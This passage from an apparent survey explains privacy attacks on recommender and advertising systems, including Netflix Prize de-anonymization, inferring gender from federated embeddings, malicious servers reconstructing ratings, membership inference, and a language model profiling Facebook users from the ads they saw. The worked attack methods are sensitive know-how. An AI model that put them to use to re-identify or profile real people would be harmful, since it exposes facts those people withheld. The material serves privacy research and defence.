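*FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by keeping equal numbers of men and women and reporting balanced accuracy. Its attacker had the embeddings of all users and the gender of 20% of them. The attacker's balanced accuracy on gender was 0.70 to 0.72 for three recommenders on the larger MovieLens dataset, and 0.69 on music data from LastFM. On MovieLens, its balanced accuracy on three age groups was 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

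This is the best evidence here that a recommender's embeddings reveal gender even when nobody entered it. But in these systems the user's embedding stays on the device, so the attacker needs a way to get it. Chai and colleagues' proof shows how for plain matrix factorization. For the neural networks that Li and colleagues tested, access to the embeddings is an assumption.

### Removing an attribute on the device

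Noise partly hides everything, including the tastes that the recommender needs. FedAU2, a method from Li and colleagues, is meant to remove one attribute and leave the rest. The device trains a small classifier to predict Ana's gender from her embedding, and at the same time adjusts the embedding so that the classifier fails. It adjusts the embedding only in rounds when the classifier is right, because when the classifier is wrong there is nothing worth removing and the change would only damage the recommendations.

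The table compares FedAU2 with Zhang and colleagues' method, which adds more noise to the parts of a model that leak more. It gives the attacker's balanced accuracy in inferring gender on the larger MovieLens dataset.

| Recommender | No protection | Noise | FedAU2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNCF | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| FedVAE | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| FedRAP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Across all their tests, Li and colleagues found that recommendation quality fell by an average of 4.5% with FedAU2 and 20% with added noise. On FedNCF, where the attacker could do little better than guess gender, FedAU2's loss was about 9%. Zhang and colleagues had found a much smaller loss with their own method. On one recommender, it cut the attacker's F1 on gender from 0.73 to 0.59, while the share of people whose set-aside film made the top 20 fell only from 8.2% to 8.0%. Different settings may explain the gap,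 but researchers also tend to tune their own methods more carefully than a rival's.

Removing the attribute can itself leak it. The device trains the classifier on Ana's true gender and sends the classifier's gradients to the server along with everything else. Suppose the classifier gives 60% for "woman" and 40% for "man". Ana is a woman, so the right answer is 100% and 0%. The prediction minus the right answer is −0.4 for "woman" and +0.4 for "man", with the negative sign marking the correct gender. These differences are factors in the gradients of the classifier's last layer.

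Li and colleagues tested a curious server that searches for invented data whose gradients match the ones it received. It identified gender correctly up to 90% of the time. To prevent this, FedAU2 multiplies part of the calculation by random numbers that the device draws itself. Some of these numbers are negative, so the signs of the gradients no longer reveal the user's gender. This cut the server's accuracy to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

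Ana would also have to tell the software which attribute to remove and what its value is. That is a small matter for gender, but for her medical condition she would have to enter the fact she has never told the service.

In Hu and Song's system, UC-FedRec, users who don't mind revealing an attribute train a classifier to predict it, and users who do mind receive a copy. Ana's device adjusts her embedding until the classifier gives every possible answer the same probability, which it can do without knowing the true one. Each user chooses which attributes to protect, so those who protect none keep their more accurate recommendations.

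UC-FedRec depends on volunteers, so it can't remove an attribute that nobody will disclose. An attacker would also have trouble inferring such an attribute, because it too needs people whose attribute is known. Protection is harder when only a few people disclose an attribute, and only to the host, because the host could train its own classifier while the users had too few volunteers to train theirs.

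### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can break the agreed procedure by choosing the film lists it sends to Ana, which makes the algebra much easier. Suppose it first sends film A with the list (0, 0). Her device predicts 0 stars, so the error is 4 and the gradient is (4, 8). Her own list doesn't change, because the device multiplies the error by zeros. Next time the server sends (1, 0), and the device predicts 1 star and returns the gradient (3, 6).

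The difference between the two gradients is (1, 2). This is Ana's list multiplied by its own first entry, so the square of that entry is 1 and her list is (1, 2). Her rating is the first number of the first gradient, 4, divided by the first entry of her list, 1. The server doesn't need to know the step size or assume that ratings are whole stars.

A device could easily refuse a list of zeros, but subtler changes are harder to spot. In RAIFLE, the server alters the features of the items it shows users (the numbers that describe each item to the model) to make users' interactions easier to reconstruct. Pham and colleagues found this much more effective than searching for data that matches the gradients of an unaltered model, and it performed well in most of their settings.

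A server may not need to tamper with the numbers. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of image models, the server follows the training procedure but chooses the model's design in advance. The design includes extra trainable numbers that record the position of each piece of an image, which made it easier to recover people's pictures. The paper calls this server "honest-but-curious", although a server that picks a design because it leaks is closer to a malicious one. Users would have little reason to object, since the design also made the model perform better.

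## What released data, models and recommendations reveal

An outside observer sees only what the host releases or displays, whereas the server in a federated recommender receives data from every user who takes part in a round. The most detailed data a host can release is the ratings themselves, without the names.

### The Netflix Prize data

In October 2006 Netflix published 100 million dated ratings for the Netflix Prize. They came from about 480,000 subscribers, roughly one in eight of its customers. Netflix replaced the subscribers' names with numbers. It told customers that they probably couldn't find themselves in the data even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, because it had released only a sample and altered some entries.

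Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacker knows a few films that the target has watched, with rough ratings and dates, and wants the rest of the target's record. A program compares this knowledge with every record in the dataset and gives each one a score:

score = sum over the known films of w × (e^(−rating gap / 1.5) + e^(−days apart / 30))

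The part in brackets is 2 when the rating and date both match perfectly, and it shrinks towards 0 as the differences grow. A film missing from a record adds nothing. The weight w is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so rarely rated films count for more.

Suppose Ana's colleague remembers her talking about two films. About 200,000 subscribers rated the first, so its weight is 0.08. Only 50 rated the second, so its weight is 0.26.

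| | Blockbuster | Obscure film | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the colleague remembers | 4 stars, 1 March | 5 stars, 10 March | |
| Record A | 4 stars, 4 March | 4 stars, 16 March | 0.50 |
| Record B | 4 stars, 1 March | not rated | 0.16 |

Record B matches the blockbuster perfectly, but so do many other records. Record A is slightly off on both films but scores three times as high, because hardly anyone rated the obscure film.

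Some record always has the highest score, even if Ana isn't in the sample. The program therefore declares a match only if the best score beats the second best by at least 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are). Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this rule by deleting the target's record and running the program again. It usually reported correctly that the record was missing.

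| What the attacker knows | Share of records the program singles out |
|---|---|
| 8 films, 2 of which may be completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days off | 99% |
| 2 films, with dates up to 3 days off | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of which may be wrong, without dates | 84% |

A rough calculation shows why so few films are enough to identify a subscriber. If 500 of the 480,000 subscribers rated one film, 500 rated another, and the two groups were independent, we would expect 480,000 × (500/480,000)², or about 0.5, subscribers to have rated both. The true number is higher because people's tastes overlap, but matching the dates of the ratings as well reduces it again. Ninety per cent of the subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

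Netflix's changes to the ratings gave little protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov asked some acquaintances for their Netflix histories and found two of them in the data. At most 1 of the first person's 306 ratings had been changed, and at most 5 of the second's 229. Heavier changes would have hidden people better but spoiled the data for the contest.

### From a record to a person

The 99% figure shows how distinctive the released records are, because Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the records themselves. Nobody put names to 99% of the records, though the figure is easy to misread that way. EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote in *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010) that someone who knew when and how a user rated six films could identify 99% of the people in the database.

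To try the attack with outside information, they compared the data with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many people post under their own names. They used only a few dozen IMDb users because the site's terms restrict automated collection. The program found two matches. The best record scored higher than the runner-up by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. They could not confirm the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

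One of these people had rated films on Netflix that he had not rated on IMDb, including *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary about Noam Chomsky, two films about Jesus and two works with gay themes. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred his politics and guessed at his religious views from these ratings. Recovering the ratings is the clearer breach, because they are facts he hadn't made public. The conclusions about his beliefs are attribute inference, and they could be wrong, like any guess based on taste.

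Subscribers sued Netflix in late 2009 under a federal law that bars video rental firms from publicly sharing their customers' film preferences (Associated Press, *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest*, 2010). Netflix had meanwhile announced a second contest, whose data would include gender and ZIP codes (Lentini, *Netflix Cancels Contest On Privacy Concerns*, 2010). The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, asked how the contest would affect members' privacy. Netflix cancelled the contest in March 2010 as part of a settlement (Consumerist, *Netflix Cancels $1 Million Contest, Settles Privacy Lawsuit*, 2010).

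In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), the two researchers called it a sad day because they had hoped for a safer release, such as one limited to customers who opted in. They had circulated a first draft of their findings two weeks after the original data came out, three years before Netflix announced the sequel.

The idea that several facts can identify someone together, even if none does so alone, dates back at least 60 years, according to the 2019 retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish everyone alive, if each answer splits the remaining people in half. Making a few fields vaguer, such as giving an age range instead of a birthday, does little to protect people when a record contains hundreds of films or places. The paper therefore argues that a company releasing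 anonymised data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals.

### Running a model backwards

When a company publishes a trained model but keeps private the records it was trained on, an attacker who knows part of a person's record can sometimes use the model to work out the rest. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson et al., 2014) called this model inversion. It studied models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and other details, and showed that someone with the model, the patient's dose and some background information could predict the patient's genetic markers.

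Suppose, to simplify, that a model predicts a weekly dose with this formula:

dose = 50 − 0.2 × age − 10 × copies of a gene variant

A patient can have zero, one or two copies. For a 60-year-old, the formula gives doses of 38, 28 or 18 milligrams respectively. If an attacker learns that this patient takes 30 milligrams, one copy fits best. Because real doses vary, the attacker also considers how common each number of copies is.

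| Copies | Share of population | Predicted dose | Probability after learning the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38 mg | 27% |
| 1 | 45% | 28 mg | 70% |
| 2 | 15% | 18 mg | 3% |

The last column assumes that actual doses typically differ from the prediction by about 6 milligrams. The model raises the best guess from 45% to 70%, and it would do the same for any patient of that age on that dose, even one whose record was not in the training data. This is attribute inference. An attacker with enough population data could have trained a similar model without the hospital's help, as Jayaraman and Evans found in their experiments with hospital records.

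A released recommender can be inverted in the same way to infer Ana's gender. If it includes the films' embeddings and the typical ratings from women and men, anyone who knows some of Ana's ratings can run Bhagat and colleagues' classifier on them. If it includes the users' embeddings, the attacker doesn't need her ratings, because those embeddings can reveal gender directly. The defence RAID aims to prevent this.

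### Embeddings of films and books

Companies also share item embeddings with outside suppliers, including those that a language model makes from film descriptions. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tested whether an attacker could identify the film or book each embedding stood for, although the numbers look meaningless to a human reader.

The attack needs no training. The attacker collects titles or descriptions from public sources and runs them through the same language model. For each leaked embedding, the attacker then ranks all the candidates from most to least similar, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

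Beková and Alves scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the right film, averaged over all rankings. If the right film comes first, second and fourth in three rankings, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. A perfect attack scores 1, and putting 5,000 candidates in random order would score about 0.002.

The experiments used popular films from MovieLens, popular books from GoodReads, and six widely used language models that turn text into embeddings. The table gives results with 5,000 items for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the models that leaked identities most.

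| What the service turned into embeddings | Films: attacker has titles | Films: attacker has descriptions | Books: attacker has titles | Books: attacker has descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Description only | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description rewritten to remove identifying names | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The attacker generated its descriptions with a language model instead of taking them from the service's catalogue, so they shared a plot with the service's descriptions but not necessarily any wording. They still matched well, and adding thousands of other titles to the attacker's catalogue lowered the scores only slightly.

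All these figures assume that the attacker knows which language model the service used. Beková and Alves tried to remove that assumption by training a small network on the output of each candidate model and checking which network best reproduced the leaked embeddings. This method identified the right model in every film and book setting they tested, but they say it works only within the set of models they tried. A service that used a private model or scrambled the embeddings would be harder to attack.

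Rewriting the descriptions helped most against an attacker who had only titles. When the attacker had descriptions, the score for films was still 0.33, more than a hundred times chance, because the plot remained recognisable. But a recommender that used the rewritten descriptions predicted ratings less accurately and ranked films less well.

Knowing that embedding number 4,017 stands for *Titanic* is dangerous only when someone also obtains the ratings, since the catalogue is public. Suppose a service shares the ratings with numbers in place of users' names and embeddings in place of film titles. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program would have no titles to compare, but Beková and Alves showed that the embeddings can make up for the missing titles.

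Suppose an attacker knows that Ana gave one film 5 stars and another 2. For each user in the data, the attacker's program compares the films that user gave 5 stars with Ana's 5-star film and takes the highest similarity. It does the same for the 2-star films and adds the two numbers. User 17 has a 5-star film with a similarity of 0.9 and a 2-star film with 0.8, for a total of 1.7. User 42 has a 5-star film with 0.4 and no 2-star films, for a total of 0.4, so user 17 is the better candidate.

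On MovieLens, an attacker who knew a small number of a user's ratings could often rank that user at or near the top. Rewriting the descriptions reduced this substantially only when the attacker had just the titles. So replacing both users and films with numbers does not necessarily anonymise a service's data if the film numbers still carry meaning.

### Purchases that move a public list

Many shops show a list of related items beside each product, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". These lists combine many people's purchases and don't include names, but Calandrino and colleagues found that someone who watches how the lists change can still learn what one person bought.

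A common measure of how related two items are is the number of people who bought both, divided by the square root of the product of each item's number of buyers. Suppose 25 people bought one obscure book, 16 bought another, and 2 bought both. The similarity is 2/√(25 × 16), or 0.10. If Ana, who owns the first book, then buys the second, the similarity rises to 3/√(25 × 17), or 0.146, and the second book may move up the first book's list of related items. If each book had 10,000 buyers with 500 in common, her purchase would raise the similarity only from 0.0500 to 0.0501.

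A single change in one book's recommendation list could come from any customer's purchase. But if the attacker knows ten books that Ana owns, and the same new book climbs the lists of seven of them in the same week, the buyer is probably someone who owns all seven. The attacker does not need an account or a fake purchase. The attack works best when Ana's known books are obscure or come from different genres, because few other people own the same combination.

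Calandrino and colleagues tried it on four sites and a simulation:

| Service | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a recommendation site that published detailed statistics on users' answers | 5 volunteers, 15 known answers each | A third of their secret answers inferred with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users, 200 known books each | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
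| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users, 500 known tracks each | For one user, 557 correct inferences at 21% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Simulated shop using the Netflix Prize data | 10,000 users, half of each history known | 4.5% of the active users' purchases inferred at 90% accuracy |

On Amazon they had no purchase records to check their inferences against, so they could only wait to see whether a customer later reviewed the item. In one case, a film with a gay theme entered the recommendation lists for five items that a frequent reviewer had discussed, and its sales rank improved sharply at about the same time. He reviewed the film within a month. This supports the method, but the inference exposed little because he had already publicly reviewed many gay-themed books and films.

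A recommender can predict what Ana might buy from what similar people bought, even if her own record is not in the data, whereas this attack works only if her record is there and works better when nobody else resembles her. In the simulated shop, the purchases that the attack found would typically have ranked below 1,000th on a recommender's list of that user's most likely choices.

In a direct comparison on Hunch, the attack got 74% of answers right and a statistical predictor got 34%. The gap would probably be smaller for real people, because the test used simulated users whose answers were each drawn at random, in proportion to how often real users gave them. Their known answers therefore gave the predictor no clue about the secret ones, while the attack doesn't depend on such clues.

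A large user base gives people some protection. Calandrino and colleagues limited the simulation to 10,000 users because, in the full Netflix dataset, most pairs of popular films get dozens of new shared ratings a day, which hide any one person's rating. Last.fm's slow updates had a similar effect, since the site refreshed its lists only once during the experiment, after four months, and mixed one user's listening with that of millions of others. Customers of large shops with huge catalogues remain exposed when they buy obscure items, because a single sale can still change a list.

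An attacker who creates fake accounts can do better against recommenders that find the users most similar to you and suggest what they bought. Suppose the recommender uses the 20 most similar users, and the attacker knows eight items that Ana has bought. The attacker creates 20 fake users who have bought exactly those eight. The 20 users most similar to any fake user are then the other 19 and Ana, so any new item the service suggests to a fake user must be one Ana bought. Eight items are enough to single out one person among hundreds of thousands of users, much as eight films were enough in the Netflix data.

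### Was her data in the training set?

A user's recommendations can also reveal whether the service trained on their data. That matters when the training group is sensitive, like the film club for people recovering from an eating disorder. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker a user's past interactions and ranked recommendations, but not the scores behind the ranking.

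To compare a user's choices with the service's suggestions, the attacker first factorizes a separate set of ratings to get a list of numbers for each item. The attacker then averages the lists for the items the user has chosen, does the same for the items the service suggested, and subtracts one average from the other. If Ana's choices average (1.0, 0.2) and the suggestions she gets average (0.9, 0.3), the difference is small, and the suggestions seem to be based on her taste. If the suggestions average (0.1, 0.8), they probably aren't.

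To learn to tell members from non-members, the attacker builds a "shadow" recommender that imitates the real one and whose members the attacker knows, then trains a small neural network on the differences it produces.

The attack worked very well when the attacker imitated the recommender closely. On MovieLens, with similar data and the right algorithm, the AUC reached 0.998 for two of the three recommenders that Zhang and colleagues tested. Results were uneven when the attacker guessed the wrong algorithm. On Amazon music ratings, three of the six mismatched combinations gave an AUC between 0.49 and 0.55, roughly chance.

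The experiment made the task easier than it would often be in practice. Non-members received the most popular items, so the attack only had to distinguish personal suggestions from a list of bestsellers. Many current services predict from whatever a user has just watched, so Ana would get personal suggestions after rating a few films, even if no model had trained on her data.

He and colleagues make this criticism in their survey and describe newer attacks. In one, the attacker opens an empty account to see what the service recommends to a stranger, then checks whether the target's recommendations look more like those or more like the target's own history. This needs no imitation recommender, so it takes much less computation, but it still relies on the service recommending popular items to strangers. In another, designed for services that personalise for everyone, the attacker queries the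 recommender many times and trains a copy that ranks items in the same order. The real service never shows its scores, so the attacker looks for signs of membership in the copy's scores instead.

He and colleagues also point out a problem that better attacks do not remove. Two people with the same taste may get the same suggestions even if the service trained on only one of them. Suggestions that fit Ana are therefore stronger evidence that the service has data on people like her than that it trained on her.

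Some recommenders built on language models put examples of other users' histories into the prompt to show the model what good suggestions look like. He et al. developed attacks that test whether a particular person was among those examples by exploiting the model's tendency to retain what is in its prompt. Unlike membership in the training data, this kind of membership leaks when the service answers a question, so training the model more carefully wouldn't prevent it.

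### What advertisements reveal

An ad reveals less about a user than a list of recommendations does, because the advertiser's aims and budget also affect who sees it. In 2022 Meta removed options that let advertisers target people by politics, health, religion or sexual orientation. Its system still chose who saw each ad, based on who was likely to respond.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested what those choices reveal. Their data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers answered questions about themselves and installed a browser plugin that copied the ads they saw on Facebook. After filtering, the data covered 891 people and about 435,000 ad views between 2021 and 2023.

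Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, first described each ad in words. For each sitting, it read the descriptions of all the ads, guessed the person's attributes and wrote down its reasons. It then read the reasons from all of a person's sittings and made an overall guess. Nobody trained it on labelled users. Chen and colleagues compared its guesses with random guesses drawn in the proportions of the Australian population, which they call a census baseline. The last column of the table adds a stricter baseline, calculated from their description of the sample.

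| Attribute | Model, with a note on Australian context | Random guesses in census proportions | Always guessing the sample's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 50% | 64% |
| Age, seven brackets | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Employment, three groups | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Education, three groups | 44% | 27% | 42% |
| Party preference, five groups | 42% | 20% | 37% |
| Income, twelve brackets | 9% | 8% | 16% |

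The volunteers were not typical Australians. Of the 891, 37% preferred Labor, 35% the Greens and only 3% the Liberal–National Coalition, one of the country's two main political forces. A second census baseline, which always gave the population's most common answer, scored 3% on party because that answer was the Coalition. Doubling the census figure of 20% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "Labor" would have been right 37% of the time.

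Using the ads, the model closed about 35% of the gap between the best fixed guess and certainty for gender, but only 7% for party. The signal for party was weak, but the model did learn something from it. Its F1, with every group weighted equally, was 0.26, compared with 0.11 for always answering "Labor". The signal for age was strong, and the model's guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. For income, the model did worse than a fixed guess.

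Chen and colleagues also conclude that an attacker does not need to follow people for long, but their main results for single sittings give this little support. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about gender 59% of the time and party 35% of the time, below the shares of users who were men and who supported Labor. Newer models did better on gender. In a test on 100 sittings, GPT-5 got 76% right, compared with an average of 74% for six human judges. None of the six models got more than 32% right on party.

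The most likely attacker is the maker of a browser extension, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, that already has permission to read the pages a person visits. Facebook would have no record of the profiling. The language model was also 52 times as fast as the human judges and cost 1/223 as much. The study tested only politics among the attributes that Meta's change was meant to protect, so it is unknown how well ads reveal health, religion or sexuality.

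### Why a fitted output describes the person

A recommender picks the items with the highest predicted scores, so anyone who knows how it scores items can infer something about the user from its choices. For example, for the woman whose list of numbers was (2.0, 0.5), the service ranked a film with the list (2.0, 1.0) above one with (0.5, 1.0). Writing her two numbers as a and b, an observer can tell that 2.0a + b > 0.5a + b, so a is positive. If the service also ranked the first film above one with the list (1.0, 3.0), then 2.0a + b > a + 3b, so a is more than twice b.

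An observer has now learned from two comparisons that the user's first number is positive and much larger than her second. A list of ten suggestions drawn from thousands of films provides many thousands of such comparisons. They narrow down her mix of tastes, but they can't reveal the overall size of her numbers, because doubling both would leave the ranking unchanged. If the first number is linked to gender, as it was in the Netflix ratings, the suggestions are also evidence of her gender.

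Observers who don't know the model can still infer attributes from statistics. Suppose 12% of people vote Green, and an advertising system shows an ad for cargo bikes to 6% of Green voters and 2% of everyone else. Someone who sees the ad then has a 29% probability of voting Green. A second, independent ad with the same skew raises the probability to 55%. This works even if neither ad mentions politics and the advertiser only wanted to sell bikes.

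If the system had shown the ad to 6% of both groups, seeing it would have left the probability at 12%. An output reveals an attribute only to the extent that the system's choice of output depends on something connected with that attribute. An observer learns nothing about a particular person from a bestseller list that is the same for everyone, but such a list is also a poor recommendation. In their plain-language summary, Calandrino and colleagues warn more broadly that any feature that adapts to sensitive actions may leak them, even if its designers don't think of it as a recommender.

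## Why encryption alone does not stop inference from outputs

Encryption can let a service choose recommendations without reading a user's ratings, which protects her from prying employees and from thieves who copy the database. But the recommendations still fit her taste, so they still reveal something about her.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. Many private recommenders use the Paillier scheme, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside them.

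A toy version uses the number 15. To encrypt a rating m, a device picks a random number r, calculates (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 225 (15²). Ana encrypts 5 stars with r = 2 and sends 68. Ben encrypts 3 stars with r = 4 and sends 154. The server multiplies the two to get 10,472, divides by 225, and keeps the remainder, 122. Whoever has the secret key, the factors 3 and 5, can decrypt 122 to 8, the total of the two ratings. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits so that outsiders can't find the factors. Fully homomorphic schemes can multiply the hidden numbers as well as add them, so a server can run a whole recommender on encrypted data.

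Secure aggregation lets a server learn the total of many users' numbers but not the individual numbers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate a film 5, 3 and 4. Each pair of users agrees on a random number, or mask, which one adds to their rating and the other subtracts from theirs. Ana and Ben choose 37, Ana and Chloe 81, and Ben and Chloe 52. Everyone then adds or subtracts hundreds until their result lies between 0 and 99.

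| User | Rating | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | + 37 + 81 | 23 |
| Ben | 3 | − 37 + 52 | 18 |
| Chloe | 4 | − 81 − 52 | 71 |

The three numbers add up to 112, which becomes 12. This is the true total because the masks cancel out. Federated systems do the same with gradients after rounding them to whole numbers, which barely affects the model according to *DisAgg* (2026).

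In multi-party computation, several organisations compute a result together from data that none of them can read. For example, Ana's device could split her 5-star rating into 61, 87 and 57, which add up to 205, or 5 after dropping the hundreds, and send each number to a different company. Each number looks random on its own. The companies can each add up the numbers they receive from all users and then combine only the totals.

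All three techniques guarantee that the parties learn only the output of the calculation and whatever follows from it. The guarantee doesn't restrict what the output may be. For example, a film service and a pharmacy could use a flawless protocol to calculate whether Ana has her condition. Cryptographers would call the protocol secure, although it gives the service the fact she wanted to withhold.

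### The argument step by step

The case that encryption alone does not prevent attribute inference has four premises:

1. A useful recommendation depends on the user's ratings.
2. Ratings correlate with sensitive attributes.
3. Encryption hides the computation and leaves its output unchanged.
4. Whoever reads the output can draw the conclusions it supports.

A service can make recommendations without looking at a user's ratings, but they won't be very good. *Nudge* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues) compared methods on the Netflix Prize data, using a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Three simple methods, one of which shows everyone the most popular films, scored between 0.11 and 0.26, while matrix factorization scored between 0.24 and 0.29. The correlation between ratings and sensitive attributes is also well established, at least for gender and, more weakly,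 for politics.

Encryption is designed to leave the output unchanged. Nudge, Henzinger and colleagues' private recommender, matched the best ordinary matrix factorization in recommendation quality, with both scoring 0.29. Cryptographers present this as an advantage over adding noise, which makes recommendations worse, but an equally accurate recommendation also reveals just as much about the user.

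Information theory can put a bound on this inference. Suppose half of a service's users are women and half are men, and 80% of women but only 20% of men like a certain romance. Before anyone sees Ana's rating, she is equally likely to be a woman or a man, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If she liked the romance, the probability that she is a woman rises to 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits. Her rating has reduced the uncertainty by 0.28 bits. The average reduction over all possible ratings is the mutual information between her attribute S and her ratings R, written I(S;R).

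Now suppose the service suggests a costume drama to everyone who liked the romance and a war film to everyone else. The suggestion also carries 0.28 bits about gender, because it shows exactly who liked the romance. No rule for choosing suggestions can exceed 0.28 bits, because gender affects the suggestion only through the rating. For any output O that the service calculates from the ratings,

I(S;O) ≤ I(S;R)

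Encrypting the calculation doesn't reduce the left side, because the suggestion stays the same. It does hide R from the host, which would otherwise have the full 0.28 bits regardless of what it suggested.

A useful suggestion can reveal nothing about gender. Suppose the service also asks about a comedy that women and men like equally often, and bases its suggestion only on that rating. The suggestion then depends on Ana's ratings, which correlate with gender, but it carries 0 bits about gender. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) presents a protocol that uses this principle to predict ratings accurately while protecting a chosen attribute. The protection comes from controlling which information the service uses, and it would work without encryption.

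### Totals that reveal one rating

Suppose a service wants the average rating of a romance film. Every device encrypts its rating, the server adds up the encrypted ratings, and only the total is decrypted. On Monday, 101 users have rated the film and the total is 412 stars. On Tuesday, Ana deletes her account, and the total for the other 100 is 407. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract and learn that she gave the film 5 stars.

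The host learns, without breaking the encryption, that Ana liked the romance, which raises the probability that she is a woman from 50% to 80%. A rule that every total must cover at least 100 people would not have prevented this, because both totals comply.

The subtraction works because the other 100 ratings stayed the same. If some had changed overnight, the difference would be less clear, but nobody can rely on that happening. A host that chooses which devices take part can also leave Ana out on purpose.

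Even groups that always differ by more than one person can expose someone. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) gives an example with three users and three rounds of training, in which a different user sits out each time. With the ratings from before, the totals are:

- Ana and Ben: 8
- Ben and Chloe: 7
- Ana and Chloe: 9

Adding the two totals that include Ana and subtracting the third gives 8 + 9 − 7 = 10, which is twice her rating. The same method works on gradients only if users' corrections hardly change between rounds, as happens when training is nearly finished or the server sends out the same model again. The paper proposes choosing the groups so that the server can never isolate one person, however it combines the totals.

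*Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) notes that the usual guarantee of secure aggregation covers only a single round. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) was the first study to measure how much a total reveals about one user's data, using mutual information. According to a summary in *ACCESS-FL* (2024), the leakage fell as more users took part and rose with the number of training rounds. Being one of 10,000 users in a single round is therefore fairly safe, but someone who uses a service for years takes part in many rounds, so more of their data can leak.

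Recommenders have a further problem, because most users have rated only a few of the items. If Ana is the only one of 100 users who has rated an obscure film, the other 99 devices contribute zeros, and the total for that film is her own correction. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a remedy in which the server gets the total for an entry only if enough honest users contributed to it. However, the method shows the server which entries each user contributed to, which in a recommender would be the list of films that user has rated.

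A malicious server can create the same situation on purpose. *MedLeak* (2024) describes an attack in which the server sends out altered models that make every user's correction zero except the victim's, so the total is the victim's correction alone. A defence in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) has users check a short code computed from the model, which they receive through several intermediate servers. If the codes don't match, someone may have received a different model, and the users stop taking part. This catches a server that sends Ana a different model, but not one that sends everyone the same badly designed model.

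### When only the user can decrypt

In all these examples, the host reads something. Suppose instead that only Ana's device has the key. The server computes on her encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer, so the host has no readable output from which to infer anything. In the bound, the host's O is empty and I(S;O) is zero.

Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, *HE-LRM*, for the type of neural network that large companies use to choose ads by predicting how likely a user is to click on them. Looking up embeddings is the hard part. To fetch row 14 of a 16-row table without revealing the row number, the device has to send 16 encrypted numbers, a 1 for row 14 and zeros for the others, and the server has to multiply them by the whole table. The tables for a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo have 33.8 million rows, so each request would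 take more than a gigabyte of encrypted data.

HE-LRM shrinks the tables by writing row numbers in base 4. Row 14 is 3 × 4 + 2, so the device looks up a 3 and a 2 in two tables of four rows each, and the server adds the results. That takes 8 encrypted numbers instead of 16. For a table with a million rows, it takes 40. Smaller tables make the predictions somewhat worse, so the service has to choose how far to shrink them:

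| Reduction in table rows | Upload per request | Upload time at 100 megabits per second | Server time, one graphics card | Server time, one processor thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,180 times | 7.8 MB | 0.6 s | 0.15 s | 88 s |
| 59 times | 48 MB | 3.8 s | 0.18 s | 95 s |
| 12 times | 207 MB | 17 s | 0.25 s | 103 s |

Devices can upload their encrypted data in advance, so the upload need not delay the answer. The server times are close to the target of 0.07 to 0.15 seconds for ordinary advertising systems, but each covers only one prediction. The graphics card made at most about 51 predictions a second, so ranking 1,000 ads for one person would take it about 20 seconds if each ad needed a separate prediction.

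The argument doesn't apply to the prediction in this design, because only Ana can read the output. But the design also requires the host to follow the agreed procedure, as Mahajan and colleagues assume. A malicious host could run a different model on Ana's encrypted data, such as one that gives a certain ad a high score only if she is probably ill. Her device would decrypt the score and, if it was high, show her the ad. If she clicked on it, the host would learn that she is probably ill.

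### How readable data gets back to the host

Suppose Ana's device decrypts her recommendations and she plays the top film. The service has to send her that film, so it learns which one she chose. After ten films, the service has a viewing history it can analyse like any other, even though it never saw a recommendation.

Clicks on advertisements work the same way, because advertisers usually want to know whether anyone clicked. The host also needs clicks to train the model. Mahajan and colleagues trained theirs on about 45 million readable records of ads and whether people clicked on them. A service that encrypted only its predictions would still collect such records from the same users.

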